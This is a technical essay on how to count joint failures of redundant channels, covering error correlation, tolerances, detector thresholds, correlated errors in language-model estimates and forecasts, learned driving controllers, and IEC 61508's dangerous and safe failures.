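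- Two channels always read half a metre too high, with small unrelated scatter. Correlation ignores the average error, so it is near zero. With a tolerance of 0.20, both channels fail on every demand, in the same direction.
- Glare on one demand in a hundred throws each estimate off by a metre, up or down at random and separately for each channel. The correlation is again near zero. Both channels fail whenever there is glare, and half the time they fail in the same direction.
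- One channel's error is always a tenth of the other's. The correlation is 1, but the better channel may never fail.

Even when errors are well behaved, their correlation alone does not determine how often two channels fail together. Suppose the channels' errors are normally distributed with mean zero, equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, and only errors on the high side count. The rate of joint failure still depends on the tolerance, measured here in standard deviations.

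| Tolerance | One channel fails | Both fail | Share of one channel's failures in which the other fails | Independence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 6.2% | 39% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.41% | 18% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.008% | 6% | 45 |

At the same correlation, the common-cause share falls from 39% to 6% and the independence ratio rises from 2.5 to 45 as the threshold is raised to three standard deviations. Someone could quote the 6% to show that the channels are nearly independent, or the 45 to show the opposite. Both figures are correct, because at three standard deviations the second channel catches 94% of the first one's failures, yet joint failures are still 45 times as common as they would be by chance.

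The ratio also depends on whether the errors must be in the same direction. If errors on either side count, each channel fails on 32% of demands with a tolerance of one standard deviation. Both fail on about 13%, compared with 10% under independence, a ratio of only 1.3. If both errors must also be in the same direction, the joint rate is 12.5%, compared with 5% under independence, and the ratio is 2.5 again.

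The figures also depend heavily on the errors being normal. Suppose each channel has its own independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and that on one demand in a hundred fog adds 10 to both. The correlation is again about 0.5. But if the tolerance is three standard deviations above the mean of a channel's total error, each channel fails on about 1% of demands, and the other fails too on more than 99% of those.

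So a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a common-cause share of 6% or of nearly 100%. An engineer who put 0.5 into the beta formula would overstate the joint failure rate about eightfold for the normal errors at three standard deviations, and understate it by half for the fog. The correlation mostly reflects ordinary errors, but joint failures happen in the tail. To estimate the joint failure rate from the correlation, an analyst also needs the tolerance, the direction of error that counts as a failure, and evidence about how the two channels behave when their errors are large.

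### Detectors and pairs of thresholds

A detector that gives a score usually also has a threshold. For example, it might score each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain a person, and raise an alarm above 0.6. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. With two detectors, each pair of thresholds has its own joint miss rate, so a designer who considers a hundred settings for each detector has ten thousand pairs to choose from.

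The next table shows how much the rate can vary, assuming that the two scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 when a person is present. The entries are joint misses per 100,000 people, with the independence ratio in brackets.

| | B misses 16% | B misses 2.3% | B misses 0.13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A misses 16%** | 6,250 (2.5) | 1,330 (3.7) | 104 (4.8) |
| **A misses 2.3%** | 1,330 (3.7) | 405 (7.8) | 46 (15) |
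| **A misses 0.13%** | 104 (4.8) | 46 (15) | 8 (45) |

When A misses 16% and B misses 0.13%, A misses about three-quarters of the people B misses. A ratio measured at one pair of settings therefore can't be assumed to hold at another. An engineer who tests two detectors at loose thresholds, where joint misses are common enough to count, could measure a ratio of 2.5 when the true ratio at the tighter thresholds used in operation is 45.

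The correlation should also be computed only over images that contain a person, because a detector can miss only when someone is there. Over a mixture of occupied and empty cells, two good detectors will both score high on the occupied ones and low on the empty ones, so their scores will correlate strongly because both are usually right.

### Errors around one question and errors across many

Correlation is the right figure for a system that averages its channels and is judged by its mean squared error. If N channels have no average bias and equally large errors, and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the squared error as much as averaging this many independent channels would:

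N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used this formula on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that nobody can simply look up. Fifteen open language models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. The error was measured in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. Fortuna and Bertalanič split each error into three parts:

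error = model's average error over all questions + its extra error on this question + scatter of this one answer

Answers in the same team scattered almost independently around a model's average for a question in one run, with a correlation between two answers of −0.010 to +0.032. Across questions, however, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models.

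Both results can hold because a model may estimate one quantity a hundred times too high and another ten times too low, while its repeated answers for each quantity scatter independently around the wrong value. Similarly, in the badly lit robot cell, the classifiers' errors were independent at any given light level but not over a whole shift. A designer would find independent errors by testing a model many times on one question, but correlated errors by testing it on many questions. The second result matters for a system in use, because it has to answer many questions.

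By the formula, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. Teams of thirty reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had scattered around the correct value. The models were fairly small by current standards, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and ran with their reasoning modes off, so stronger models might do better.

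The measured correlation depends on the method. Averaged over each question, the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.827. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.67 when Fortuna and Bertalanič used methods less sensitive to extreme values, one of which dropped the 43 questions with extremely large or small answers. The models also tended to be wrong in the same direction. All fifteen overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion.

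Even the ranking of individual models depends on the tolerance. These are the percentages of answers that were wrong by more than each tolerance for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Meta's llama3.1-8b and Mistral's mistral-7b.

| Tolerance in powers of ten | gpt-oss-20b | llama3.1-8b | mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.7 | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| 1 | 47.5 | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| 2 | 30.5 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 | 20.1 |

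Mistral's model is slightly better than Meta's at the first three tolerances and clearly worse at the last. The joint failure rate for any pair of models would depend just as much on the choice of tolerance.

Letting team members see each other's answers increased agreement but barely changed accuracy. In teams of five, each member saw the others' answers and revised its own, twice. The spread within teams fell by 93%, but the variance of the error shared by a model's answers to each question fell by a median of only 0.9%. For most models, at least three of the five members ended with exactly the same number on at least half of the questions. The teams had turned many different wrong answers into matching ones, which are worse for a voter.

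### When the reference number is wrong

Fortuna and Bertalanič also checked the answer key, using both kinds of tolerance. They flagged a question if the middle half of the models' estimates lay within one power of ten of each other and the models differed from the key by at least 1.5 powers of ten. This flagged 29 of the 529 questions. They could check the value independently for only four of these, and in all four the models were right. Most of the others were badly posed.

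As with class labels, only outside evidence can show whether the key is wrong or the models gave the same wrong output, and such evidence existed for only four questions. The rule would also miss a key that is wrong by less than 1.5 powers of ten. Still, removing all 29 questions reduced the average error that the models shared per question by only 5.3%, so the kind of error the audit can find explains little of the correlation.

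A rounded answer key can produce joint errors even when every channel is right. A second set of 500 questions comes from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and its key records only the power of ten. If the true answer is 8 million, the key gives 1 million, and a perfect estimate has an error of 0.9 on a log10 scale. With a tolerance of 0.5, two perfect channels would both be scored as wrong, in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that every answer to a given question has the same offset.

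### Forecasts of yes-or-no events

A forecast that an event has a 70% chance of happening is also a score, but its reference output is only 0 or 1. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors, defined as forecast minus outcome, had correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, an average of 0.77. Spiro concluded that the models act as "a single oracle with noise".

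The figure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. If one model always forecast 0.3 and another always 0.6, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, although neither forecast would contain any information about the events. For a better, less extreme baseline, suppose half the events happen, and each model's forecasts average 0.65 for those that do and 0.35 for those that don't. Suppose also that the forecasts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently between models. Their errors then have a correlation of about 0.75, and their mean squared error is 0.1625, close to the 0.161 that Spiro measured for Claude. If the standard deviation is 0.3 and the mean squared error stays the same, the correlation is about 0.45. The baseline for judging 0.77 is therefore well above zero, and depends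 on how widely each model's forecasts vary.

Spiro compares his result with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found between human forecasters. These figures are comparable only if that research also scored probabilities against yes-or-no outcomes. A better test would be to correlate each model's errors with those of individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions.

To check whether the models had seen the answers in training, he removed 154 questions on which all three were confident and correct, and the average correlation rose to 0.78. But that filter removes only joint successes, so the remaining 414 questions are harder. On those, GPT-4o had a mean squared error of 0.242 and Gemini 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The shared outcome dominates the errors of forecasts that carry so little information.

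Calculating a joint failure rate from probability forecasts requires a definition of failure, because a forecast of 60% is not right or wrong by itself. One definition would count the questions on which two models both gave at least 90% to something that did not happen, or at most 10% to something that did. Another would count every forecast on the wrong side of 50% as a failure. Under that rule, if an event did not happen, a forecast of 49% is a success and a forecast of 51% is a failure, though they differ by only two percentage points.

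## Trajectories and learned controllers: failing together over time

A forecast can be checked against the event it predicts, but no such event shows whether a steering command was right. A *trajectory*, the path and speed that a controller plans for the next few seconds, can differ greatly from what a good human driver did and still be safe, while one that nearly matches the human's can clip a parked car. Anyone counting how often two learned controllers fail together must therefore define what makes a trajectory wrong and the period in which both must go wrong. Controllers are also more complicated to assess than classifiers because each output changes the next input.

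### Several right answers

Suppose a box lies in the middle of a road and a car can pass it on either side. The car hits the box if their centres come within 1.2 metres of each other. A safety rule requires 1.5 metres, and the road is wide enough for 2.5 on either side. The safe positions therefore form two strips, one on each side of the box, and the positions between them include those where the car hits the box.

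For a distance estimate, the acceptable values lie next to each other, so an engineer can set a comparison tolerance wide enough to accept any two of them. This doesn't work for avoiding the box, because there are safe positions on both sides of it. A car 2.0 metres to the left and a car 2.0 metres to the right are both safe, although they are 4 metres apart. Cars at 1.9 and 1.1 metres on the left are less than a metre apart, but the one at 1.1 metres hits the box. A comparator that treats a large gap as an error would reject the two safe cars and accept the pair that includes a crash.

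If one channel plans to pass 2.0 metres to the left of a box and the other 2.0 metres to the right, averaging their plans sends the car straight into it. The system would crash although neither channel had made a mistake, so counting only channel errors would miss the failure. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, give this as their reason for not averaging the steering commands of several networks. They let the most confident network steer instead. A selector that keeps switching between a left-hand plan and a right-hand plan could also steer the car into the box, and they leave safe switching to future work.

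### Distance, rules and outcomes

An analyst can call a trajectory wrong because it lies too far from a reference, breaks a safety rule, or ends badly. Suppose a human driver passed the box 2.0 metres to the left, and the analyst uses this path as the reference output with a tolerance of 1 metre.

| Planned position | Within 1 metre of the human's path | Keeps the 1.5 metres | Avoids the box |
|---|---|---|---|
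| 1.9 m left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2.0 m right | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.3 m left | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1.1 m left | Yes | No | No |

If one channel plans 1.3 metres left and the other 1.1 metres left, neither is wrong by distance, both are wrong by the rule, and one is wrong by outcome. If both plan 2.0 metres right, their outputs are identical and wrong by distance, but not wrong by the rule or by outcome.

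Distance is the easiest criterion to compute. Average displacement error is the mean gap between the planned and recorded positions, and final displacement error is the gap at the end of the plan. Neither needs a simulator. But if the human driver passed on the left, all channels that pass on the right are counted as failing together, even if that was also a valid choice. A wrong label has the same effect on two correct classifiers. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also identifies this penalty on valid alternatives as a weakness of scoring against recorded drives.

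Rules handle both sides of the box without trouble. NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a four-second plan against recorded traffic, combines several rules in one score. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula as

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision, and DAC for staying on the drivable area. The terms in brackets score time to collision, comfort and progress. NC and DAC act as gates, so a violation can reduce the whole score to zero. The gates are more useful for counting joint failures because a zero there is clearly a failure, while 0.85 on the other terms isn't obviously one. An extended version of the score does not penalize a violation that the human driver also committed, so it depends on the reference path again.

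A rule about other road users also depends on a prediction of where they will go. The planner in *SafetyNet* (2021) switches to a fallback trajectory when the learned one would leave the drivable surface, touch the predicted path of another vehicle or break certain other limits. In simulation, this cut collisions by 95% and increased passive driving by 29.5%. If an analyst applies one such check to two channels, a wrong prediction can make the check wrongly pass or reject both plans.

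Outcomes need no such prediction, and a collision is hard to dispute, but it is difficult to assign to a channel. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, searched simulated traffic for crashes by Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combines a camera with a radar. In one case a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead. The radar gave 3.9 metres, while the camera gave 11.8 with very low confidence. Openpilot's rules required a confident camera detection, so the system treated the road ahead as clear, and the car accelerated into the cyclist. The car crashed even though, with a tolerance of, say, 1.5 metres, only the camera was wrong.

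Zhong and colleagues distinguished faults from failures for this reason. They defined a fault as a time step at which the combined output is further from the truth than the best single sensor by more than a tolerance, and a failure as a collision. They excluded faults that cannot do serious harm, and they didn't try to trace a crash to one fault, because several may have contributed. Instead, they reran each crash with a rule that always picks the sensor closest to the truth, and blamed the original combination only if the crash disappeared. They found more than 150 such cases.

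The same device gives a workable definition of coincident failure by outcome. The channels fail coincidentally if each would have crashed when driving alone through the same event. Without these separate runs, an analyst can't tell whether the channels failed together or the rule for combining them was bad.

### Does driving have a ground truth?

Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues that perception errors and driving errors need different treatment. Perception has a clear ground truth. Two people will agree that a car is ahead, so engineers can count how often the system misses it. Driving policy, the choice of what to do next, has no such ground truth. People may disagree about whether it is safer to yield at an intersection or go first, and they often judge the choice with hindsight after an accident. The safer choice also isn't always better, since a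 car that crawled past every row of parked vehicles would rarely hit a child but would block the street. Mobileye concludes that regulators should formally define which risks are reasonable.

Mobileye has an interest in this conclusion. Its published model, Responsibility Sensitive Safety, sets safe distances from assumptions about the worst that other road users might do. Mobileye claims that a vehicle that follows the model will never cause an accident, and it sets a target of zero failures for its driving policy. If a regulator adopted the model's boundary, a policy that respected it could, by definition, hardly fail. The remaining failures to measure would be those of perception, where Mobileye can draw on data from billions of miles of its customers' driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) make a similar argument for the company in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous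 driving*. They want self-driving systems to fail no more often than humans, but say this is not enough without a published boundary between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

The claim about perception has two problems. Two people will agree that a car is ahead, but not that it is 41 metres ahead, so a position needs a tolerance. The more serious problem is that Mobileye defines a perception error as one that "inevitably leads to a crash". Whether a missed car leads to a crash depends on the speed and steering of the vehicle that missed it, which policy determines. The definition therefore depends on the "what would happen next" reasoning that, in the argument, only policy requires.

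Counting something as an error only if it makes a crash inevitable also fits redundant channels badly. Mobileye runs a camera subsystem alongside a lidar and radar subsystem. If the camera subsystem misses a car and the other detects it, no crash is inevitable, so neither has made an error. To get a failure rate for each subsystem, an engineer has to ask what would have happened if it had been driving alone. Mobileye also says that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. That holds only if their misses are independent, and using different sensors doesn't guarantee that they are.

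The claim about policy holds up better, but it rules out less than it seems to. No single trajectory past the box is the right one, so distance from a reference is a poor test. But two people would agree that a plan through the middle of the box is wrong, and a written limit such as 1.5 metres would settle most cases in between. An analyst can therefore count failures by defining a set of wrong outputs, without identifying a unique right one. The limits in Mobileye's own model could define that set. Analysts would still have to decide where to put the limits and whether a car that is merely too slow has failed.

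### Frames, events and whole drives

A controller works continuously, so it has no natural unit for counting failures, like the photograph for a classifier. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets the driver look away from the road. For obstacles, BMW counted failures per encounter, and a sensor failed if it didn't detect the obstacle early enough for a full stop. Lane keeping has no separate encounters, so BMW counted those failures per hour.

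A worked example shows how much the unit can matter. An obstacle is visible for 30 camera frames. Channel A misses it in frames 1–12 and channel B misses it in frames 9–20. Designers often require a detection to last several frames, so that a flicker in one frame doesn't trigger the brakes. Suppose each channel must detect the obstacle for a run of consecutive frames and complete the run by frame 15.

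| Required run | A completes it at | B completes it at | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 frames | Frame 15 | Frame 3 | Neither fails |
| 5 frames | Frame 17 | Frame 5 | Only A fails |
| 8 frames | Frame 20 | Frame 8 | Only A fails |
| 10 frames | Frame 22 | Frame 30 | Both fail |

With a required run of 10, both channels fail, although B detected the obstacle in each of the first eight frames. They miss the same frame only four times, in frames 9–12. Each channel misses 12 of the 30 frames, so independence would predict 4.8 shared misses, and the independence ratio per frame is 0.83. An analyst who counted frames would conclude that the channels share slightly fewer misses than independent channels would, while one who counted encounters would record a coincident failure.

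Neither the deadline nor the required run is arbitrary, because both affect whether the car stops. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, the car travels at 60 km/h, and it would reach the obstacle at frame 30. It starts to brake 0.3 seconds after a channel completes its run, at 7 metres per second squared, the deceleration that Werling and colleagues use. If v is the speed, a the deceleration and d the distance left when braking starts, their formula for the speed at impact is

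√(v² − 2ad)

A run completed at frame 15 leaves 20 metres for braking, and the car stops about 16 centimetres short of the obstacle. With a run of 5, A alone completes it at frame 17 and the car hits the obstacle at 24 km/h. With a run of 10, the car would hit it at 46 km/h with A alone and at the full 60 with B alone. Both channels therefore fail under the longer run, but by very different amounts, which a count of failures does not show.

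Longer units create the opposite problem, because they can count independent failures as coincident. Suppose a drive includes 100 obstacles and each channel fails on one in a hundred, independently. A given channel fails at least once on 63% of drives, so both fail at least once on 40%. Both fail on the same obstacle in only 1% of drives. The common-cause share is 1% when counted per obstacle and 63% when counted per drive, although the failures are independent. If the other channel can take over immediately, the obstacle is the better unit. If a failed channel stays switched off until the end of the drive, the drive matters too, because the remaining channel has to cover every later obstacle alone.

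Where a system combines its channels also matters. If A detects an obstacle only in odd frames and B only in even frames, they never miss the same frame, but neither detects it in two consecutive frames. A system that requires a run of detections from each channel separately would fail to react. A system that first combines the channels in each frame, counting a detection by either, would have an unbroken run from the start.

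Joint failures are also scarce when the unit is long enough to be meaningful. In an example by Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrian encounters. Even if the sensors' failures overlapped as much as possible, the test would contain only one joint miss. They say the difficulty with the beta factor and similar models lies in "estimating the dependency parameters from the rare failure events". Counting frames instead gives many more data points, but consecutive frames of one obstacle provide nearly the same evidence.

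### Comparators that wait

Two correct channels can also disagree briefly because they don't run in step. Knight and Leveson explain that the two programs in the Airbus A310's slat and flap control run on separate microprocessors that are not synchronised. If a command jumps and one processor acts on it a moment after the other, the outputs differ by the whole jump until it does, although neither program is wrong. It therefore makes sense that the comparator has a delay as well as a threshold.

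A designer has to choose the threshold and the delay together, and the delay postpones the response. At 60 km/h a car covers more than 8 metres in half a second, which in the frame example is the difference between stopping and hitting the obstacle at 39 km/h. A wrong output that lasts less than the delay may also reach the actuators without being blocked. Aircraft flaps move slowly enough to tolerate this, but steering at speed is much less tolerant.

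*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes a comparator that adds up steering disagreement over time. The primary channel was Tesla's Autopilot, and the second was a neural network that computed its own steering angle from a forward camera. The comparator clipped each angle to 10 degrees either way, divided it by 10, and summed the differences between the channels over one second, or 30 frames. A sum above 10, an average difference of about 3.3 degrees, counted as a disagreement.

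This rule and one that requires a persistent difference can give opposite results on the same outputs. Suppose a comparator triggers when the difference exceeds 3 degrees for 15 frames in a row. A steady difference of 3.2 degrees triggers the comparator but not Fridman's rule, because it sums to only 9.6 over a second. A difference of 10 degrees for 12 frames sums to 12 and triggers Fridman's rule, but it is too short to trigger the comparator.

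Fridman and colleagues tested whether the disagreement predicted a *disengagement* within the next five seconds (the driver or Autopilot ending automated driving). It did so with 90.4% accuracy on windows sampled evenly from periods with and without a disengagement. Disengagements are much rarer in real driving. If all 6,500 disengagements fell in the 420 hours of driving they used, and both error rates were about 9.6%, roughly four in five alarms would be false.

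A disengagement is also only a proxy for an Autopilot error, and it does not capture errors that both channels made without anyone intervening. There may be many such errors, because the second network learned to steer from Autopilot's own driving. Where Autopilot habitually took a bend badly and nobody stepped in, the network was trained to treat Autopilot's steering angle as correct.

### Failures in the log and failures in operation

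In that comparison, only Autopilot steered while the network ran in the background, so every image the network received came from a position that Autopilot had steered to. The same is true of any test in which one channel drives and another only computes, and it can make the logged number of joint failures too low or too high.

Suppose channel B has a small bias, so that each second it plans a path that would take the car 5 centimetres further to the right. Channel A is driving and keeps returning the car to the centre of the lane, so the log never shows B more than 5 centimetres off. If B took over and never corrected the drift, a car with 85 centimetres to spare on that side would leave its lane after 17 seconds. An analyst using the log would estimate B's failure rate, and therefore the joint failure rate, to be zero.

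The log can also show too many joint failures. If A approaches a junction too fast, the car may reach a point where no command from A or B can prevent a crash. The log then shows a joint failure, although B might have slowed down 50 metres earlier if it had been driving. Running the test again with B in control and A in the background reveals some of these cases, but a voted or averaged output would take the car to yet other positions. The relevant joint failure rate is the one in the states the combined system reaches.

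Engineers have studied the single-channel version of this problem for years. An *open-loop* test gives a controller recorded inputs, so the controller, like a background channel, cannot affect what it receives next. In a *closed-loop* test, its actions determine what comes next. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery, and recommends treating their scores only as auxiliary indicators. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a benchmark that falls between the two types. It simulates what the car's sensors receive but replays the recorded paths of other vehicles, so the car can drift off course but the other vehicles will not react.

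Wang and colleagues, at Bosch, measured how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop ones, using published results for planners tested both on recorded drives and on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. For seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the recorded path and closed-loop score, where −1 would be perfect because a smaller distance is better. The seven pairs of figures in their table give only about −0.14. Distance was a poor guide by either figure, and UniAD, the planner closest to the recorded paths, had the second-worst closed-loop score.

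NAVSIM's rule-based score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. SafeDrive was one exception, coming third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop despite having the best marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for slow driving. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the scoring, because they say the version used for these eight planners moves such penalties into a separate measure. Timeouts could still play a part, though. Wang and colleagues also propose a "snowball effect", in which a car that drives slightly too slowly misses a green light, falls behind and runs out of time. Their data are consistent with this effect but don't test it.

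In closed-loop tests, Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same planner at about 5 points out of 100, and one planner, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 or 73.86 depending on how the benchmark treats slow driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that the usual comfort thresholds were fitted to expert driving sampled ten times a second, and that earlier work had not examined whether they remain meaningful in closed-loop tests. A rule for deciding when a trajectory is wrong therefore also depends on the sampling rate.

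Averages like these also can't show whether two planners fail together. SparseDriveV2 completed 70% of the 220 Bench2Drive routes without an infraction and DriveSuprim 60%, so they failed on about 66 and 88 routes. Both could have failed on anywhere from 0 to 66 of the same routes, with about 26 expected if their failures were independent. Finding the actual number would require both planners' results for each route.

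### Experiments with redundant steering

*Model Fusion* (Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues, 2018) applied N-version programming to steering. It took three networks from a public self-driving challenge, Chauffeur, Autumn and Rambo, and fed them road images with simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in brightness and contrast. A voter compared the three steering angles in pairs, discarded any angle that differed from two that agreed, and averaged the rest, giving more weight to networks that had been accurate before. The combination's typical error against the recorded steering was 40% lower than the three networks' average.

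The average of the three networks is easy to beat because it includes the weakest one, but Wu and colleagues also report that the combination beat Autumn, which did well in all conditions. Chauffeur did poorly in snow and Rambo in fog, which is encouraging because channels that do poorly on different inputs are less likely to fail together. But Wu and colleagues give no joint failure rate, and their voter would measure one poorly. It reports a double error only when all three outputs differ. If the correct steering angle is 0 degrees and two networks output 6 and 6.5, the voter discards the 0 as a single error and steers at about 6. The agreement thresholds also came from each network's largest past error, so one very bad frame in the earlier data could make them wide enough to treat almost any outputs as agreeing.

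Wu and colleagues used still recordings, so no error could build on the one before. Lee and colleagues put their networks in control of a real vehicle, one-fifth the size of a car, on an oval track. One network steered from satellite positioning, one from a left camera and one from a right camera. All three learned from 100 laps driven by an automatic controller. Each network estimated its own uncertainty, and the least uncertain one steered at any moment. The researchers counted a failure when the vehicle hit the edge of the track and could not continue.

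When each network drove alone with artificial noise on its sensor, it crashed promptly in all ten trials. Together, the three networks completed three runs of 17 laps without a crash. The experimenters added noise on only six laps of each run, so the evidence for redundancy comes from 18 laps. Even if those laps were independent, 18 laps without a crash would be compatible with a crash rate of up to about 15% per noisy lap.

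The satellite network normally steered 73% of the time. It steered 23% of the time when its own signal was noisy and 84% when both cameras were. Lee and colleagues did not disturb all three sensors in the same laps, so they could not observe all three networks failing together, which is the failure that matters most in a one-of-three system. Their method also depends on a network being unsure when it is wrong. The noise did make the networks less sure, raising the satellite network's uncertainty by orders of magnitude and doubling that of a disturbed camera network. But the method would have given the steering to a network that was wrong and confident, even if the other two were right.

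## Hazardous and benign errors

A *hazardous error* can lead the system into a dangerous state. A *benign error* reduces comfort, speed or availability but does not create danger. For example, a car that reads a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit may drive into a junction without slowing down, while a car that reads a 60 km/h limit as a stop sign halts on an open road. A count of simultaneous errors gives both mistakes the same weight, although only the first could send the car into crossing traffic.

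### Dangerous and safe failures in IEC 61508

Hardware engineers already separate failures in this way. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a dangerous failure stops a safety function from working when needed. The term also covers any failure that "decreases the probability that the safety function operates correctly when required", according to Analog Devices' blog post *Safe vs Dangerous*. A safe failure triggers the safety function when it isn't needed, or makes that more likely, according to the definition reproduced in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*.

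In the robot cell, the safety function is to stop the robot. A classifier that misses a person fails dangerously, and one that reports a person in an empty cell fails safely. The safety consultancy exida thought the 2010 definitions in IEC 61508 lacked clarity and proposed simpler ones that fit this case well. Its *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* (2010) defines a dangerous failure as a failure to respond to a demand, and a safe failure as one that gives the fail-safe output without a demand.

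The 2010 edition added "no effect" failures, which are neither dangerous nor safe. In these, a part of the safety function fails without directly affecting the function. Iddir's *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function* (2015) instead defines every failure without dangerous potential as safe. If a classifier mistakes a deer warning for a cattle warning and the car slows down just the same, the error is a safe failure under Iddir's definition and a "no effect" failure under the 2010 edition. Benign errors include both safe and "no effect" failures. The definitions may change again in the third edition, which The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists as expected in early 2027.

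The 2010 definition suits redundant channels because it counts a channel's failure even when the other channel makes up for it. If one classifier misses a person and the other stops the robot, the miss still made a stop less likely, so it is a dangerous failure of that channel. Analog Devices understands that IEC added the clause about probability for redundant systems, but gives an example where the clause causes trouble. If a chip fails dangerously when its ground pin comes loose, a designer may add a second ground pin. Either pin coming loose now makes correct operation less likely, so on a strict reading the safer chip has twice the dangerous failure rate. With two classifiers, an analyst can avoid this problem by scoring each one as if it worked alone and counting the joint events separately.

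The direction of an error can matter more than its size. In another of Analog Devices' examples, a gas sensor with a stated accuracy of ±2% must protect people from concentrations above 10%, which can kill. A stuck bit makes it read 1% too low. This failure is arguably dangerous because it makes an alarm less likely, while a reading 1% too high would be safe. One could also argue that neither error has any effect, since both are within the stated accuracy. An acceptance tolerance of ±2% would score both readings as correct.

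A tolerance can also exaggerate the danger. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats a learned component's distance estimates as normally distributed and calculates the probability that they fall outside a safe range. It compares this probability with a limit based on how many dangerous failures per hour the standard allows and how often the system must respond. If the safe range extends equally far on both sides of the true distance, about half of the estimates outside it put the object too close. A robot acting on those estimates would usually make the benign error of stopping too early.

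### The same mistake in different situations

Whether a wrong label is hazardous depends on the true class, the predicted class and the situation.

| True sign | Output | Situation | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 60 limit | Busy junction | Car drives into crossing traffic | Hazardous |
| 60 limit | Stop | Nobody behind | Car halts for no reason | Benign |
| 60 limit | Stop | Lorry close behind | Lorry may hit the car | Hazardous |
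| 60 limit | 80 limit | Sharp bend | Car may leave the road | Hazardous |
| 60 limit | 80 limit | Traffic jam at 20 km/h | No change | Benign |

*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) draws a related distinction between an error, which is a wrong answer, and a failure, in which the component can no longer do its job as required. It suggests giving each situation its own failure probability, as hardware engineers do for different temperatures. For two channels, this would mean a separate joint failure rate for busy junctions, open roads and so on, which also helps account for the shared difficulties that make channels fail together.

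Missing a pedestrian is not always hazardous either. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced Mobileye's safety model, calculates how far a pedestrian could move before stopping. It assumes that she takes half a second to react and can speed up or slow down at 2 metres per second squared. If she is standing still, a car must stay half a metre away. If she is running at 10 km/h, the paper requires roughly 15 metres, though by my arithmetic its assumptions give only about 5. On either figure, missing a pedestrian 3 metres from the car's path is benign if she is standing still and hazardous if she is running towards it.

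### Misses and ghosts

In perception, the dangerous failures of a protection system correspond to *misses*, which are real objects that the system does not report, and the safe failures correspond to *ghosts*, which are reported objects that do not exist. A miss is *safety-critical* if it leaves the car without a response that the real situation requires, and a ghost is safety-critical if it triggers an emergency response that the real situation does not require.

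Designers have good reason to worry more about misses than about false detections. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) notes that a system may have no effective way to catch a missed pedestrian during operation, whereas filters may catch many false detections. A designer can therefore reduce misses in training by accepting more false detections, and rely on the filters to remove them.

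The ghosts that get through can still cause a crash. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), an Intel white paper, argues that a ghost may make the car brake or swerve uncomfortably but won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. It also says that drivers "often follow too close", so this condition often fails.

Suppose two cars travel at 108 km/h, 20 metres apart, and a ghost detection makes the front car brake at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind reacts after one second and brakes just as hard. By then the front car is 29 km/h slower, and this difference remains while both brake, so the second car hits the first at that relative speed about two seconds later. A gap of just over 30 metres would have prevented the collision. If the front car had braked at only 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind could have matched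 its speed by braking at 4, and the gap would have shrunk by only about 2 metres.

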